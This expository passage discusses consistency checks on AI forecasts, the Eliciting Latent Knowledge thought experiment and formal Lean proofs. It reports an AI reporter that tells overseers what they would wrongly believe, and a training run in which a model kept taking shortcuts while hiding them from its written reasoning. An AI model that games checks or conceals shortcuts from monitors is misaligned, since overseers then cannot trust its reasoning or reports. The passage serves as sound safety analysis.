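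The models almost always passed simpler checks, so tests like the negation one may no longer reveal much about the best models. Longer reasoning did not make them more consistent. The most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

Current models still make inconsistent forecasts about related events. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about events based on stock returns and computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against their forecasts. The inconsistency was substantial, and it increased when the events had more logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to a question could increase the profit tenfold.

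### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistent forecasts tend to be less accurate, correcting them seems reasonable. One method replaces a set of forecasts with the nearest consistent set. For example, it changes forecasts of 60% that an event will happen and 60% that it won't to 50% each. The sum of the two squared errors then falls from 0.52 to 0.50 whether or not the event happens. The improvement is certain but small, because the correction uses no new information about the event.

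The correction can also make a good forecast worse. Suppose the correct probability of an event is 90%, and a model gives 90% for the event and 50% for its negation. The nearest consistent pair is 70% and 30%. This change reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.16 to 0.08, but it makes the forecast for the event 20 points too low.

In two experiments, making a model more consistent on some rules did not make it more consistent on others. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to state the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations on rephrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions and adjusts its answers until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies among them. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules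 used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and its forecasts did not become more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, also found that adjusting forecast probabilities to make them consistent can reduce accuracy. They instead fine-tuned a second language model to read the reasoning behind each forecast and reconcile the contradictions, which improved both consistency and accuracy. Unlike the probabilities alone, the reasoning can show which of two conflicting forecasts has better support.

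### Honest reporters and human simulators

Training a model to pass consistency checks does not necessarily make its answers reflect the information in its internal activations. Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), using the example of a vault containing a diamond. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show. A second model, the reporter, takes the first model's internal activations as input and answers people's questions about the vault. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answers.

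Two very different reporters could do well in this training. An honest reporter translates what the first model represents about the vault into answers people understand. A human simulator works out what a person looking at the camera's pictures would believe. Both give the same answers as long as that person's beliefs are correct.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The first model represents the theft, but people see nothing wrong.

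| Question | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | No | Yes |
| Is the diamond missing? | Yes | No |
| Does the camera picture show a diamond? | Yes | Yes |
| Is something blocking the camera's view? | Yes | No |

Each reporter's answers are consistent, so logical checks on these answers cannot tell the reporters apart. One correct label for the first question could, but a person who relied on the picture would answer yes, and training on that label would favor the human simulator.

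People's beliefs are not always consistent, so enough consistency checks might expose a model that copies their mistakes. But training the model to pass those checks could also teach it to simulate a more careful person, who reasons consistently from the same misleading picture.

Better labels would help, and people could produce them by taking more time, using other AI systems to investigate, or staging thefts so that they know what happened. But the same problem would remain for any trick that this process missed, because the reporter could simulate what these better-informed people believe.

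Another approach is to penalize complicated reporters, since simulating a person's reasoning seems more complicated than reading an answer off the first model. But if that model represents the world in unfamiliar terms, translating them into human concepts could be even more complicated. A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness, because an honest translation may take longer than a rough simulation of human beliefs.

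Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal with one plausible way to fail. Their argument shows that consistency does not identify the honest reporter, but it does not show that training will usually produce a dishonest one. Consistency does not single out the truth in contrast-consistent search either, and the method's probes sometimes tracked a stated opinion instead.

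### A penalty on written reasoning

People can also check the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but this check becomes less useful if training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

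Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) explains that this was a small run and not part of any production model. A passage quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the main results:

- Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Characteristics of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

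If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in vocabulary therefore makes the improvement look much larger than it was. A person searching the reasoning for shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end.

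In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change. Both a model that takes no shortcuts and one that takes them silently satisfy the constraint "do not discuss shortcuts". Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

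### Formal proofs

In mathematics, passing a check can be enough to establish a result, within a limited scope. Lean, a programming language, checks that each step of a proof follows from axioms and earlier results. If a proof passes, the theorem as stated follows from the axioms, provided the checker works correctly. Nobody needs to know the proof in advance or understand how the model found it.

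A recent example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof, which its model Claude had written in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it passed a check by the tool comparator. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's entire mathematics library.

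Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run with 1,000 AI agents. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem, along with definitions and 47 proved results from the first project. A program checked each submitted proof and could accept or reject it without comparing it with the first project's proof. The agents finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the earlier one.

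Lean cannot determine whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem requires a, b and c to be greater than zero. Suppose someone had accidentally written that a must be less than zero, while still requiring it to be a natural number. No such number exists, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof. Every step of that proof would be valid, but it would be a degenerate solution because it would not prove Fermat's theorem.

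The final statement is short enough for a person to check, but the intermediate definitions can be harder to compare with the mathematics they represent. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026), AI agents examined parts of the September proof in two rounds of comparison. One important step shows that certain curves are "modular". The paper behind the proof defines modularity by geometric properties, while the Lean code requires certain numbers computed from the curve to match the coefficients of a function called a modular form.

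Asher did not find a formal proof connecting the two definitions, though none of the differences established a mathematical error. Modular curves do not appear in the final theorem, so the missing proof does not affect it. Anyone using the intermediate result with the geometric definition would still have to prove the connection.
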